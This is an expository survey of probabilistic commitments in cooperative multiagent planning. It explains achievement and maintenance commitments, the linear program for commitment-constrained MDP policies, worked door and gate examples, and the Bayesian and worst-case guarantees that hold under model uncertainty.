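# Commitments about behaviour in cooperative multiagent planning

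## Why agents that plan together make commitments

In cooperative multiagent planning, several agents (robots, programs or people) each plan their own actions toward a shared goal. A commitment is one agent's promise to another about some consequence of its future behaviour. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, give the example of an agent that promises to free a tool by a certain time. If the two agents' work interacts only through the tool, the second agent can plan everything else on its own. Similarly, a car's turn signal tells other drivers which road the driver means to take out of an intersection. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023) point out in *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments* that this information matters most for safety, more than other details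 the driver could share, such as her fuel level or deadline.

The agent that makes the promise is the provider, and the agent that plans around it is the recipient. Since the provider's actions may fail, the promise usually includes a probability, as in "the door will be open by step 2 with probability at least 0.9".

### Planning for one agent

Most of this literature describes an agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a start state and a horizon $H$, which is the number of steps the agent has. Its transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and its reward function scores states or actions.

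*Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (Durfee and Singh, 2015) gives the example of a robot that can open a gate for a person by flicking a switch. Each flick works with probability 0.7. In the simplest version, the robot stands beside the switch and has two steps, at each of which it either flicks the switch or does nothing. The state records the time and whether the gate is open. Suppose each flick reduces the robot's reward by 1 unit.

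A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation the agent may be in. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ at step $h$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows that policy to the end:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=h+1}^{H} r_t \;\middle|\; \pi,\; s_h = s\right]$$

Under the policy "flick until the gate opens", the robot always flicks once and flicks a second time with probability 0.3. Each flick has a reward of −1, so the policy's value is −1.3. The gate is open at step 2 with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The policy "never flick" has value 0 and is optimal if only the robot's own reward counts, but it leaves the gate shut.

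The path through the gate is worth 10 to the person and a detour is worth 4. She must choose between them at the start, and she gets nothing if she waits and the gate stays shut. Without a promise from the robot, she takes the detour and the pair earn 4. If the robot promises that the gate will open with probability 0.91 and acts on that promise, she waits, and the pair can expect 9.1 − 1.3 = 7.8. Any probability above 0.4 is enough for her to wait, so she doesn't need to know the details of the switch, the number of tries or the robot's losses.

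### Why planning for a team is hard

Anyone can find the best pair of plans for the gate by hand, but the general problem is harder. Researchers usually model it as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). All agents act in one world, whose next state and reward depend on everybody's actions together, but each agent receives only its own observations. A joint policy gives each agent a rule for choosing its actions from the history of its observations, and the planner looks for the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, in a 2000 conference paper, mention two robots that push a box. Talking takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so the planner has to decide what each robot will do between messages, when it has only its own sensor readings.

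The number of candidate plans grows very fast. An agent with two possible actions and two possible observations, acting for five steps, can face 31 different histories. It therefore has 2³¹ deterministic policies, or about two billion. A pair of such agents has more than 10¹⁸ joint policies.

No search method can remove this difficulty in general. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, the 2002 journal version of that conference paper, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that for two or more agents the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP) when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP contains the problems that an imaginary machine that always guesses correctly could solve in exponential time, and a complete problem is among the hardest of them. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm,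 so this one has none either. If NEXP also differs from ordinary exponential time, as most theorists believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time. An MDP, by contrast, can be solved in polynomial time. The short-horizon problem for a single agent with partial observations (a POMDP) falls in between and is complete for polynomial space.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The environment draws two squares of a board at random, shows one to each agent, and asks each agent which tile belongs there. The agents avoid a penalty on every draw only if both answer from a single tiling of the whole board that obeys the rules about which tiles may lie side by side. They cannot confer after the draw, so they must agree on the tiling beforehand. The board can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem. The problem is hard even when the agents' combined observations would reveal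 the state completely, because it is enough that each agent holds a different part of what the team knows.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives two further consequences. With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance. With a finite horizon, no polynomial-time method can turn the team's problem into a single-agent POMDP of manageable size, unless several complexity classes that most theorists think are distinct are actually the same.

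These are worst-case results about exact solutions to arbitrary problems, and problems with particular structure can be much easier. Goldman and Zilberstein showed in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2004) that the problem becomes easier when the agents' transitions and observations are independent and the agents jointly see the full state. Teams that need to coordinate are rarely that independent, but many come close, because their agents mostly work separately and interact at only a few points.

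### Ways to coordinate

Agents can divide the work of coordination in several ways, which differ in what the agents must communicate to one another and what they must work out.

| Method | What the agents communicate | What the agents compute |
|---|---|---|
| One central planner in control | Every observation to the planner, every action back | One decision problem over all states and joint actions |
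| Sending whole policies | The provider's action for every history it might meet | The recipient's best response, including what the provider may have seen |
| Predicting teammates | Nothing, or a forecast now and then | A model of the provider's workings, then the recipient's own plan |
| Commitments | A condition, a time and a probability | Each agent's own plan; the provider's must also satisfy the promise |

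In their 2023 article, Zhang and colleagues grant that a central decision maker with direct control of all agents would coordinate them most efficiently. They object on practical grounds that the agents are often in different places with limited sensing and communication, and that a centre adds a bottleneck and a point of failure. A centre that only plans, then leaves the agents to act without contact, avoids constant communication but has to solve the Dec-POMDP.

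Sending whole policies leaves the recipient with a single-agent problem, since a teammate with a fixed policy behaves like part of the environment. Witwicki and Durfee (2010), in *Influence-Based Policy Abstraction for Weakly-Coupled Dec-POMDPs*, note that even this problem is in general prohibitive to solve, because the recipient must reason about everything the provider might have observed. Sending whole policies also restricts the provider. Durfee and Singh observe that each agent in a joint policy must execute exactly the policy it has received, whereas an agent with a commitment may follow any policy that meets it. A robot with three steps at the switch and a promise of 0.9 can use any one of those steps for other work without disrupting the person's plan.

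A factory's delivery date depends on its suppliers, workers and shippers. A provider could list such conditions, but the recipient usually couldn't observe them or judge beforehand how likely they are to hold. The provider is better placed to combine them into one probability, but that forecast is still weaker than a promise. In the Coordinators programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, agents sent one another updated probabilities as events unfolded and replanned in response. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) object in *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty* that such a probability only describes the provider's current plan. If the provider changes that plan, which it is free to do, the recipient is left calculating with a probability that no longer applies. A commitment, by contrast, restricts which plans the provider may adopt.

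A commitment can have drawbacks for both agents. It restricts what the provider can do, and a promise about one moment leaves the recipient to guess what will happen before and after. Whether the commitment is worthwhile depends on how closely the agents' problems are related.

### The transition-decoupled model

Commitments work best where agents are nearly independent and affect one another only through a few identifiable facts. Witwicki and Durfee gave this setting a formal shape, the transition-decoupled POMDP. For one provider and one recipient, the recipient's state splits into two parts, $s = (l, u)$. The part $l$ holds the features that the recipient controls, such as its position. The part $u$, the commitment feature, is something that only the provider can change, such as whether a gate is open. The recipient's transition function then factors into two terms:

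$$P(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h) = P_u(u_{h+1} \mid u_h)\; P_l(l_{h+1} \mid l_h, u_h, a_h)$$

Here $a_h$ is the recipient's action at step $h$. It appears only in the second term because the person cannot open the gate. The feature $u$ appears in both terms because the state of the gate determines whether she can step through. The full model has another term for features that no agent controls, such as the time of day or the temperature. It also gives each agent a reward that depends on its own state and action. The team's reward is typically the sum of these rewards, and it never falls when one agent's reward rises.

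One of Witwicki and Durfee's examples is a satellite that can plan a route for a rover on a distant planet. The satellite's planning task takes two hours and succeeds with probability 0.8. Without the route, the rover needs six hours to reach its site; with it, the rover can get there in three hours with probability 0.9. The rover's $u$ is the fact "path planned", and the satellite's cameras and other duties enter the rover's model only through that fact. The model may also include the weather if the rover can observe it, because a cloudy morning may keep the satellite from taking pictures and so make a route in the afternoon less likely. The multiagent model lets agents alter the effects of each other's later actions but not of simultaneous ones, so it excludes teams such as two robots that push a box together.

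The term $P_u$ is the provider's influence, which fully describes how the provider's policy changes the commitment feature over time. Witwicki and Durfee define influence more generally as a summary of the provider's policy that is sufficient for the recipient to plan optimally. Oliehoek's *A Blog about Influence* (2022) gives the everyday example of a traveller whose route is flooding. She needs to predict when the lowest stretches will become impassable, but she can ignore how the water moves.

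Describing one agent's influence on another can take far less information than describing the policy that produces it. Suppose that one rover must prepare a site before another can profit from a visit, and that the preparation can finish only at time 4, if at all. The second rover then needs only the probability that the site is ready at time 4. Any two policies of the first rover that differ only in what it does after time 3 have the same influence, so the planner can treat them as the same. If the preparation may finish at any time, the influence becomes a list with one probability per time step. A commitment normally fixes a lower bound on one entry in that list, and how much more of the list the provider should send is a separate question.

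To test whether this compression saves work, Witwicki and Durfee compared a search over influences with two established methods that search over policies. They used sets of 25 randomly generated problems in which one satellite task affects one rover task. As they narrowed the time window of the satellite's task, the influence search became much faster, while the other methods took about as long as before. They called the result preliminary. Each problem had two agents and one point of contact, which is the most favourable case, and they expected less benefit for tightly coupled agents. Their later paper, *Towards a Unifying Characterization for Quantifying Weak Coupling in Dec-POMDPs*, uses measures of coupling to explain why decoupled methods like this one do well on some problems and poorly on others.

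### Origins and scope

Artificial intelligence researchers used the word "commitment" before they attached probabilities to it. Munindar Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, traces it to the planning research of the 1970s, where it meant a single agent's attachment to its own plan, and planners tried to keep such attachments few. As research on multiagent systems took off in the 1980s, researchers explained teamwork by joint intentions and mutual beliefs. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Singh himself argued that a commitment between agents is instead a social relation, owed by a debtor to a creditor, which no combination of mental states can replace. Xuan and Lesser (1999), in *Handling Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Commitments*, built on this work by adding the chance of failure. In their example, an agent pledges a task with an expected quality of 4.8, but the task fails 20% of the time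 and depends on another that also fails 20% of the time, so the pledge is useful in only 64% of cases. Witwicki, Durfee, Zhang and Satinder Singh (no relation to Munindar) later reformulated the idea using MDPs.

Much research on social commitments concerns self-interested agents, which others can rely on only if breaking a commitment would bring penalties or damage their reputation. The decision-theoretic work mostly sets that problem aside. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agents are cooperative and compare the provider, the agent making the commitment, to a surgeon who shares the patient's aims. The operation may still fail, or the surgeon may discover a more urgent problem partway through and treat that instead, but the patient can still have had good reason to trust her. It is hard to specify what the surgeon has promised, because she controls her actions but not their results.

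## Stating a commitment and finding a plan that keeps it

A provider that knows its own MDP can calculate, for any policy, how likely it is to have a door open or a job finished by a given time. In their 2020 article, Zhang and colleagues use this probability to define what the provider promises. A probabilistic commitment has three parts:

$$c = (\Phi, T, p)$$

Here $\Phi$ is a set of the provider's states, for example all those in which the door is open. $T$ is a time no later than the horizon $H$, and $p$ is a probability. The provider keeps the commitment if it follows a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

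$$\Pr(s_T \in \Phi \mid s_0, \pi) \ge p$$

The same definition extends to providers that are unsure of their own model, but they face extra difficulties, which come in the next section.

The recipient needs to know $T$ as well as $p$. *On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments* (Durfee and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that can promise an operator an analysis within two minutes with probability 0.95, or within one minute with probability 0.5, because its faster tool works in fewer cases. If the agent makes the two-minute promise, the operator's best plan is to prepare for the result. If it makes the one-minute promise, she does better to start the analysis herself as a backup, and she gains less from the agent's help.

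Let $\Pi_c$ be the set of policies that satisfy the inequality. The commitment is feasible if this set contains at least one policy. The provider then picks the policy in $\Pi_c$ with the highest value. Raising $p$ can only remove policies from the set, so a stronger promise never increases the provider's own best reward.

### Achievement and maintenance

In the two-agent model of the previous section, the recipient is interested in the commitment feature $u$ and wants it to have the value $u^+$. The set $\Phi$ then contains the provider's states in which $u = u^+$. In their 2023 article, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two forms of commitment by the value of $u$ at the start:

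$$\text{achievement:}\quad \Pr(u_T = u^+ \mid u_0 = u^-) \ge p$$

$$\text{maintenance:}\quad \Pr(u_T = u^+ \mid u_0 = u^+) \ge p$$

An achievement commitment is a promise to bring about a condition that does not yet hold, such as opening a locked door. A maintenance commitment is a promise to keep a condition that already holds until time $T$. The article's example is a housekeeping robot that has to close an open door to clean behind it. The robot can clean elsewhere first, but moving other doors may create a draft that blows this one shut. Suppose each step of cleaning nearby has a 5% chance of shutting the door. The door is still open after two such steps with probability 0.95² ≈ 0.90, and after three with probability 0.86. A robot that has promised to keep the door open until step 3 with probability at least 0.9 must therefore spend at least one of the three steps somewhere that causes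 no draft. After step 3, it may close the door.

Both formulas refer only to time $T$, which is enough because the article assumes that $u$ changes at most once, so a door that is open at the start and at time $T$ cannot have closed in between. If a door can open and then close again, the recipient may need one promise that it will open and another that it will stay open long enough for her to get through. The two forms lead to almost the same planning problem for the provider but differ much more for the recipient, whose side is discussed later.

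### Forecasts and restrictions

The previous section contrasted the predictive reading of $p$, a forecast of the provider's current plan, with the prescriptive reading, a promise that restricts the provider's choice of plan.

Xuan and Lesser take the predictive view, and their example of a pledge with a 64% chance of being useful shows the difficulty with it. The provider's plan has two tasks, each of which succeeds 80% of the time. The first finishes at time 60 and the second, which the recipient needs, at time 120. In half of all cases the first task fails or finishes with low quality, and a different plan then looks better to the provider. If the provider always switches to that plan, it completes the promised task in only 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of cases. The 64% forecast is correct only if the provider always keeps to the original plan.

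Xuan and Lesser's remedy is to give the recipient more information. The provider announces at the start that time 60 is a checkpoint, and that the pledge will still stand afterwards with probability at least 0.5. The recipient can then prepare both for a cancellation and for the chance of success rising to 80%, which happens if the first task goes well. Xuan and Lesser also hold that the provider should cancel only if it would lose more by keeping the pledge than the recipient would gain. A recipient with a good channel of communication can do well under these rules, but one that must plan now and act without further messages still has no firm number to plan with.

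On the prescriptive reading, the provider must choose a policy that fits the number it has promised. A provider that has promised 0.64 cannot switch whenever the first task goes badly, because that policy delivers 0.4. If it wants to keep the option of switching, it can promise 0.4 instead. The provider may still abandon the task in some circumstances, as long as it accounted for them when it calculated $p$.

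Stating a commitment as a probability also specifies how much risk an agent may take, which earlier logical accounts leave open. Those accounts usually let an agent drop its part of a joint goal when it believes that its part has become impossible, that the goal is no longer worth pursuing, or that a partner has already given up. Durfee and Singh object that these conditions give an agent little guidance about what to do before one of them holds. For example, the conditions leave unclear whether the agent must avoid an action that has a small chance of making the goal impossible, and what it should do if every available action has such a chance. If the provider promises a probability of $p$, it may take any such risks as long as they add up to no more than $1 - p$ over the whole policy.

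The logical tradition has a concept close to this definition, the conditional commitment, such as a seller's promise to deliver if the buyer pays. The seller doesn't break this promise by failing to deliver to someone who hasn't paid. Zhang and colleagues regard a probabilistic commitment as the same kind of promise with the conditions left unlisted. The provider guarantees only that, under its policy, the courses of events that lead to $\Phi$ have a total probability of at least $p$.

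Durfee and Singh think that agents that don't plan with MDPs could also make such promises, although they call their ideas on this speculative. Many agents work from a library of plans. Each plan describes one expected course of events and fails if events take another course, whereas a policy includes an action for every state and so cannot fail in this way. An agent with a plan library could promise to carry out one plan from a stated set and stay free to switch within the set. The promise would then be only as reliable as the least reliable plan in the set, so the agent would need a way to rank its plans by reliability.

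### Why bad luck is not a breach

The inequality in the definition starts from $s_0$, the provider's state when it makes the promise. Durfee and Singh therefore count a commitment as fulfilled if the provider follows a policy that was likely enough to succeed from that state, whether or not the door actually opens.

The surgeon from the previous section shows why. Suppose an operation cures 90% of the patients who receive it, but in 5% of cases the surgeon finds a more urgent problem after she has begun and treats that instead. Before she starts, the chance of a cure is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so she can promise a chance of at least 0.85. If the operation fails or she treats a more urgent problem instead, the patient is not cured, but she has still kept her promise. She would break it if she also stopped for minor problems that her policy did not allow for, because the chance of a cure could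 then fall below 0.85.

The probability of 0.9 is calculated from the start, as an average over the situations that the provider may get into. Its chance of success will be higher than 0.9 in some of them and lower in others. The provider could hardly use a stricter rule that required at least 0.9 at every moment, whatever had happened so far. At time $T$ the door is either open or shut, so the probability is either 1 or 0. The stricter rule would therefore forbid every policy that ever ends with a shut door, which would turn a promise of 0.9 into a promise of certainty.

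Under the definition, the provider also has to meet only the stated probability. Durfee and Singh stress that a provider that promises 0.1 may follow a policy that succeeds only 10% of the time, even if it could do better. This is weaker than a promise to do one's best, but it leaves the provider effort for its other work, and a recipient who needs more can ask for a higher $p$.

Müller (2006), in *A Question of Trust*, had already proposed using an agent's strategy to judge whether it fulfils a commitment. In his account, commitments vary in stringency, and an agent fulfils one if its strategy is at least as stringent as the commitment requires. The decision-theoretic definition replaces this ordering with a number that the provider can compute and the recipient can use in her calculations.

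### The linear program

The provider must find the best policy in $\Pi_c$. It can't try them all, since even a small MDP has a great many deterministic policies and infinitely many randomised ones. Linear programming, the standard method for maximising a linear function under linear constraints, finds the best policy without trying each one.

If the unknowns are the action probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$, the problem isn't linear, because the chance of reaching a state at step 2 is a product of choices at earlier steps. The solution is to use different unknowns. The occupancy measure $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the provider takes action $a$ in state $s$. Since each state includes the time, the provider can visit it only once, so $x(s,a)$ is the probability that the provider reaches $s$ and takes $a$ there. In these unknowns, Zhang and colleagues write the provider's problem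 as follows:

$$\max_x \; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

subject to

$$x(s,a) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

$$\sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \delta(s', s_0) + \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{for all } s'$$

$$\sum_{s \in \Phi_T} \sum_{a} x(s,a) \ge p$$

The objective is the expected total reward, which weights each reward by the probability that the provider collects it. The inequality $x(s,a) \ge 0$ rules out negative probabilities. The next equation requires the probability that the provider acts in $s'$, on the left, to equal the probability that it reaches $s'$, on the right. The term $\delta(s', s_0)$ equals 1 for the start state and 0 for all others, because the provider always begins at $s_0$.

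The last line is the commitment. $\Phi_T$ contains the states at time $T$ that belong to $\Phi$, so the left side is the probability that the condition holds at that time. If $T$ is the end of the horizon, the final states need a dummy action with no reward so that they have an occupancy too. Maintenance commitments use the same line with their own time and probability.

Once a solver has found the best $x$, the provider recovers its policy by division:

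$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}$$

Without its last line, this is a standard linear program for an ordinary MDP. A commitment adds a single inequality, so the provider's problem can still be solved in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. The provider does no worse by ignoring how it reached a state, because every policy with memory has the same occupancies as some policy without memory.

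The provider finds the highest feasible $p$ by removing the last line and maximising its left side instead of the reward. This is the same as solving an MDP in which the only reward is 1 for being in $\Phi$ at time $T$. A probability is feasible exactly when it is no higher than this maximum, so the provider can check a request before agreeing to it.

### A door and two steps

A small example can be solved by hand. The provider has two steps. At each it can either work, which pays 2 at step one and 4 at step two, or try to open a locked door, which pays nothing and succeeds with probability 0.8. Once the door is open it stays open, and the provider works for the rest of the time. The commitment is that the door will be open after both steps. There are four deterministic policies:

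| Step one | Step two, if the door is still locked | Expected reward | Probability that the door is open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 6 | 0 |
| Work | Try | 2 | 0.8 |
| Try | Work | 4 | 0.8 |
| Try | Try | 3.2 | 0.96 |

A provider that tries only at step one loses the 2 it could earn there but works at step two whether or not the try succeeds, so it earns 4. One that tries again after a failure earns 4 only if the first try succeeds, which gives expected earnings of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The door then stays shut only if both tries fail, so the highest feasible probability of opening it is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. Trying only at step two is never sensible, because trying only at step one gives the same probability and earns twice as much.

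Suppose the recipient asks for 0.9. Let $t_1$ and $w_1$ be the probabilities that the provider tries and works at step one. Let $t_2$ and $w_2$ be the probabilities that it reaches step two with the door locked and then tries or works. Let $o$ be the probability that it reaches step two with the door open. The linear program is

$$\max \; 2w_1 + 4w_2 + 4o$$

subject to

$$t_1 + w_1 = 1, \qquad t_2 + w_2 = w_1 + 0.2\,t_1, \qquad o = 0.8\,t_1, \qquad o + 0.8\,t_2 \ge 0.9$$

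with no variable below zero. The solution is $t_1 = 1$, $w_1 = 0$, $o = 0.8$, $t_2 = 0.125$ and $w_2 = 0.075$. The provider always tries at step one. It finds the door still locked with probability 0.2, and it should then try again with probability 0.125 / 0.2 = 0.625. Its expected reward is 4 × 0.075 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.5.

This policy is best because it gets as much probability as possible from the try that loses the provider less reward per unit of probability. The try at step one reduces the reward by 2 and adds 0.8 to the probability, a loss of 2.5 per unit. A second try reduces the reward by 4, but it happens only in the 20% of cases where the first fails, so the average loss is 0.8. It adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the probability, a loss of 5 per unit. The provider therefore gets 0.8 from the first try and the remaining 0.1 from the second, which reduces its reward by 0.5 on average and leaves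 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The probability at which the loss per unit changes, here 0.8, is a breakpoint. Breakpoints become useful when the two agents choose a commitment together.

The best deterministic policy that keeps the promise is to try both times, which is worth only 3.2. It succeeds with probability 0.96 when the recipient asked for 0.9, and the excess reduces the provider's value by 0.3. A randomized policy can achieve exactly 0.9. With a single commitment, it needs to randomize in at most one state, because a linear program of this form always has an optimal solution with at most one random choice.

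Requiring a deterministic policy can also make the computation much harder. For example, a provider might face any of 50 equally likely situations, where helping the recipient reduces its own reward by a different amount and has a different chance of success in each. If it must either definitely help or definitely not help in each situation, it has to solve a knapsack problem, which means choosing items to fit a limited capacity, and no known method does this quickly in all cases. If it can choose randomly, it ranks the situations by reward lost per unit of success probability, helps in the lowest-ranked ones until it meets its commitment, and needs to randomize in at most one.

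A coin toss also helps in a variant of the gate problem from Durfee and Singh's 2015 paper. The only switch always works but stands where a crowd may gather. The robot's average total reward is −3 if it goes to the switch and −0.8 if it stays away. A robot that has promised to open the gate with probability at least 0.5, and must decide before it knows about the crowd, can toss a fair coin and expect −1.9. With a deterministic policy, it would have to open the gate every time and expect −3.

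If the provider's first try at the locked door fails, it will try again with probability 0.625 and succeed with probability 0.8 if it does, so the chance that the door will be open drops to 0.5. The provider is still keeping its promise of 0.9, because before the first try there was an 80% chance that the door would be open after one step and a 20% chance of this situation, and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

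A provider that always goes back to work after a failure opens the door with a probability of only 0.8, so it breaks the promise even though the recipient finds the door open on most days. A provider that follows the optimal policy also goes back to work after 37.5% of failures, but it keeps the promise. The two may act identically on a single day, so it is hard for anyone else to tell bad luck from a breach.

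### Rewarding the provider instead

Another way to make a provider take a promise into account is to add a reward for keeping the promise to the provider's MDP. In *Coordinating Highly Contingent Plans*, Goldman, Musliner and colleagues (2008) did this for teams in the Coordinators programme. As their software builds an agent's MDP, it checks in each state whether the agent has satisfied a commitment, violated it, or done neither so far. The software adds an extra reward for satisfying the commitment and a penalty for violating it, and the agent then plans as usual.

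In their simplest problem, agent A can choose a task worth 100 or one that is worth 1 and succeeds with probability 0.8. Only the second task can enable a task of agent B's that is worth 10,000 and also succeeds with probability 0.8. B's alternative is worth 100. If each agent plans alone, both choose the safe 100 and the team gets 200. If A commits to the enabling task and B relies on it, the team can expect 6,400.8, or 6,420.8 if B can see whether A has succeeded before it chooses. If A gets a bonus only when it succeeds, the bonus must exceed 124 for A to choose the enabling task, and any larger bonus leads to the same behaviour. Bonuses suit this problem well because A has only one way to help, and it either helps or doesn't.

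Suppose the provider at the locked door receives a bonus $b$ if the door is open at the end. Its best policies are then worth 6 if it never tries to open the door, $4 + 0.8b$ if it tries only at step one, and $3.2 + 0.96b$ if it also tries again after a failure. With a bonus below 2.5 it never tries. With a bonus between 2.5 and 5 it tries once, and the door is open for the recipient with probability 0.8. With a bonus above 5 it also tries again after a failure, which raises the probability to 0.96. No value of $b$ makes a probability of 0.9 the provider's unique best choice. At exactly 5, trying only once and trying again after a failure are both worth 8, as is every random mixture of them, so the provider has no reason to prefer the mixture that delivers 0.9.

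The right bonus also depends on the provider's other rewards. If its rewards for work double to 4 and 8, the two thresholds double to 5 and 10. A bonus of 6, which used to lead to 0.96, now leads to 0.8, and the recipient may not know about the change. Under the constraint, a promise of 0.9 still guarantees at least 0.9, and the same policy is still optimal.

Goldman and colleagues acknowledge that setting the size of the rewards is a problem. A penalty proportional to the failed task's value isn't enough, because that task may enable another, which may enable a third. Their agents also planned mainly for cases where everyone keeps their commitments, and could be left without a policy if an important commitment failed. The researchers therefore used very large rewards and penalties, which push a provider towards the highest probability it can reach even if the recipient needs less. They leave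 a more principled method to future work and mention constraints on the policy as related research.

Their method had practical advantages, however. They applied it to problems with up to nearly 100 agents, where even a single agent's MDP had too many states to list. The linear program above needs a complete list of states. A bonus can also guide any planner that maximises reward, including one that explores only part of the state space.

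A bonus also lets the provider weigh the reward it would lose by keeping a promise, which a constraint does not. Under a constraint, the provider must meet the promised probability however much reward it loses, even if the last bit of probability requires a large loss and hardly benefits the recipient. If every unit of probability were worth the same amount to the recipient, a bonus of that amount per unit would lead the provider to the best policy for the team. But the value of a promise to the recipient usually depends on what she plans to do with it. The person at the gate in the previous section gains nothing from a probability below 0.4, because she takes the detour anyway. She also has to know the probability before she can choose, and a bonus in the provider's MDP doesn't give her that information.

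### Effort and outcomes

One objection to the whole approach is that the recipient needs an open door, and the provider's efforts don't help her if the door stays closed. On this view, a promise about effort is worth less to her than a promise about outcomes, and the provider gets credit for keeping its word even when she gains nothing.

Zhang and colleagues answer that in an uncertain world an agent can commit only to what it will attempt. The provider at the locked door can't raise the probability of an open door above 0.96, so it can't honestly promise one without qualification. If agents could promise only what they can guarantee, neither this provider nor the robot at the gate in the previous section could make a promise.

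The promise also demands more than "effort" may suggest. Trying hard in some unspecified way isn't enough, because the provider must follow a policy that leads to the outcome with the stated probability. The recipient needs that probability to decide whether to wait, prepare a backup or choose another route. A contract that compensates her for failures may reduce her losses, but she still wouldn't know how often to expect a failure.

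This reply works well if the recipient cares about her average result and the provider's model is accurate. It is less reassuring if she can't tolerate even one failure. She can ask for a higher $p$, up to the provider's maximum, but if that is still too low, she needs a plan that doesn't depend on the door.

An inaccurate model is a more serious problem. Durfee and Singh assume that the provider's model is correct and leave other cases out of scope. Suppose the provider believes that each try succeeds with probability 0.8 when the true probability is 0.5. The policy it expects to open the door with probability 0.9 then does so with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 × 0.5 ≈ 0.66. Even a provider that always tries again reaches only 0.75, so no policy could have kept the promise. The provider still calculates that it has done everything it promised, but the recipient has planned around a probability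 that is much too high.

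## Changing the plan after learning something new

A provider that doesn't know its exact model may still know which models are possible. Suppose the lock on the door is either loose or stiff, and each try opens it with probability 0.8 if it is loose and 0.5 if it is stiff. Each case gives the provider a different MDP with the same states and actions. In general, the provider has a list of $K$ MDPs, which may differ in their transition probabilities $P_k$, their rewards $R_k$ or both. One of them is the true model throughout, and the provider gradually learns which one by observing its state and rewards as it acts.

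The provider may learn something that makes it want to change its plan, for example that its other work brings a high reward. It is allowed to change the plan, but its promise has to hold for everything it does from the start, including such changes.

### Two kinds of guarantee

With several possible models, a promise of probability $p$ can mean two things. Durfee and Singh, with Zhang and two other colleagues, proposed the Bayesian version in 2016 for providers with unknown rewards, and Zhang and colleagues extended it in their 2020 article to unknown transitions. The provider starts with a prior $\mu_0$, which gives each model a probability, and the promise must hold on average over the prior:

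$$\sum_{k} \mu_0(k)\, \Pr\nolimits_k(s_T \in \Phi \mid s_0, \pi) \ge p$$

In their 2017 paper, Zhang and colleagues use no prior and require the promise to hold in the worst case:

$$\Pr\nolimits_k(s_T \in \Phi \mid s_0, \pi) \ge p \quad \text{for every } k$$

In both versions the policy $\pi$ may depend on everything the provider has seen so far. If the provider has two steps and tries the lock until it opens, it succeeds with probability 0.96 if the lock is loose and 0.75 if it is stiff. If a loose lock and a stiff one are equally likely, the provider can promise up to 0.855 on average but only 0.75 in the worst case.

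A commitment can hold on average across the possible models and still fail completely in one of them. In an experiment from the 2020 article, a robot in a six-cell maze promises to be at the exit at the final step with probability at least 0.5. One cell contains food (a reward of 1), fire (a reward of −1) or nothing, with equal probability. The best plan is to stay with the food if there is any and go to the exit otherwise. The robot reaches the exit in two of the three cases, so it keeps its promise, but it never arrives if the cell contains food, even if the recipient is waiting there.

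The Bayesian guarantee therefore suits a recipient who cares about her average result over many occasions, each with a fresh draw from a well-founded prior. If the maze stays the same from day to day, the robot either always reaches the exit or never does. The worst-case guarantee is better if the prior is a guess, or if the recipient couldn't tolerate the outcome in the unlucky model, but one improbable model can determine what the provider can promise. For example, the provider could promise nothing if the list included a lock that never opens.

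Bordais and Raskin (2026) proved in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* that the highest probability a provider can guarantee in every model equals the highest it can guarantee on average under the least favourable prior. Suppose a provider has two keys, only one of which fits, and time for one try. If it believes the first key fits with probability 0.8, it can promise an average success probability of 0.8 by using that key. The least favourable prior is 50–50, under which it can promise only 0.5. It can also guarantee 0.5 whichever key fits, by tossing a coin to choose. For promises of certainty, the two guarantees are the same under any prior that gives every model some probability, because a plan that sometimes fails in one model cannot have an average of 1.

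### Why the provider can't start afresh

The provider cannot always change plans by choosing, at every step, the best plan that achieves the original $p$ from the current state, because such a plan may not exist. Zhang and colleagues show this with a four-state example. The provider starts in A and promises to be in D after two steps with probability at least 0.8. After the first step, it is in B or C and knows which of two reward functions is true. One of its two actions leads from B to D with certainty, and the provider reaches B often enough to keep the promise by always taking this action there. From C, however, no plan reaches D with probability 0.8.

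The original promise already allowed for this bad luck, so a provider in C should be free to take whichever action it now knows yields more reward.

The rule also fails in B, where a plan to reach D with probability 0.8 does exist. Suppose the provider reaches B with probability 0.8 and can't get from C to D at all. If it replans in B to reach D with probability 0.8 instead of 1, its overall probability of reaching D is only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

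### Planning for every belief or for the average reward

The provider can avoid replanning if it decides in advance how to respond to everything it might learn. Its belief $b = (s, \mu)$ combines its current state with the current probability of each model. When it takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and moves to $s'$, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

$$\mu'(k) = \frac{\mu(k)\, P_k(s' \mid s,a)\, 1[r = R_k(s,a)]}{\sum_j \mu(j)\, P_j(s' \mid s,a)\, 1[r = R_j(s,a)]}$$

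The bracketed term is 1 if model $k$ predicts the observed reward and 0 otherwise. One failed try raises the probability that the lock is stiff from 0.5 to 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71.

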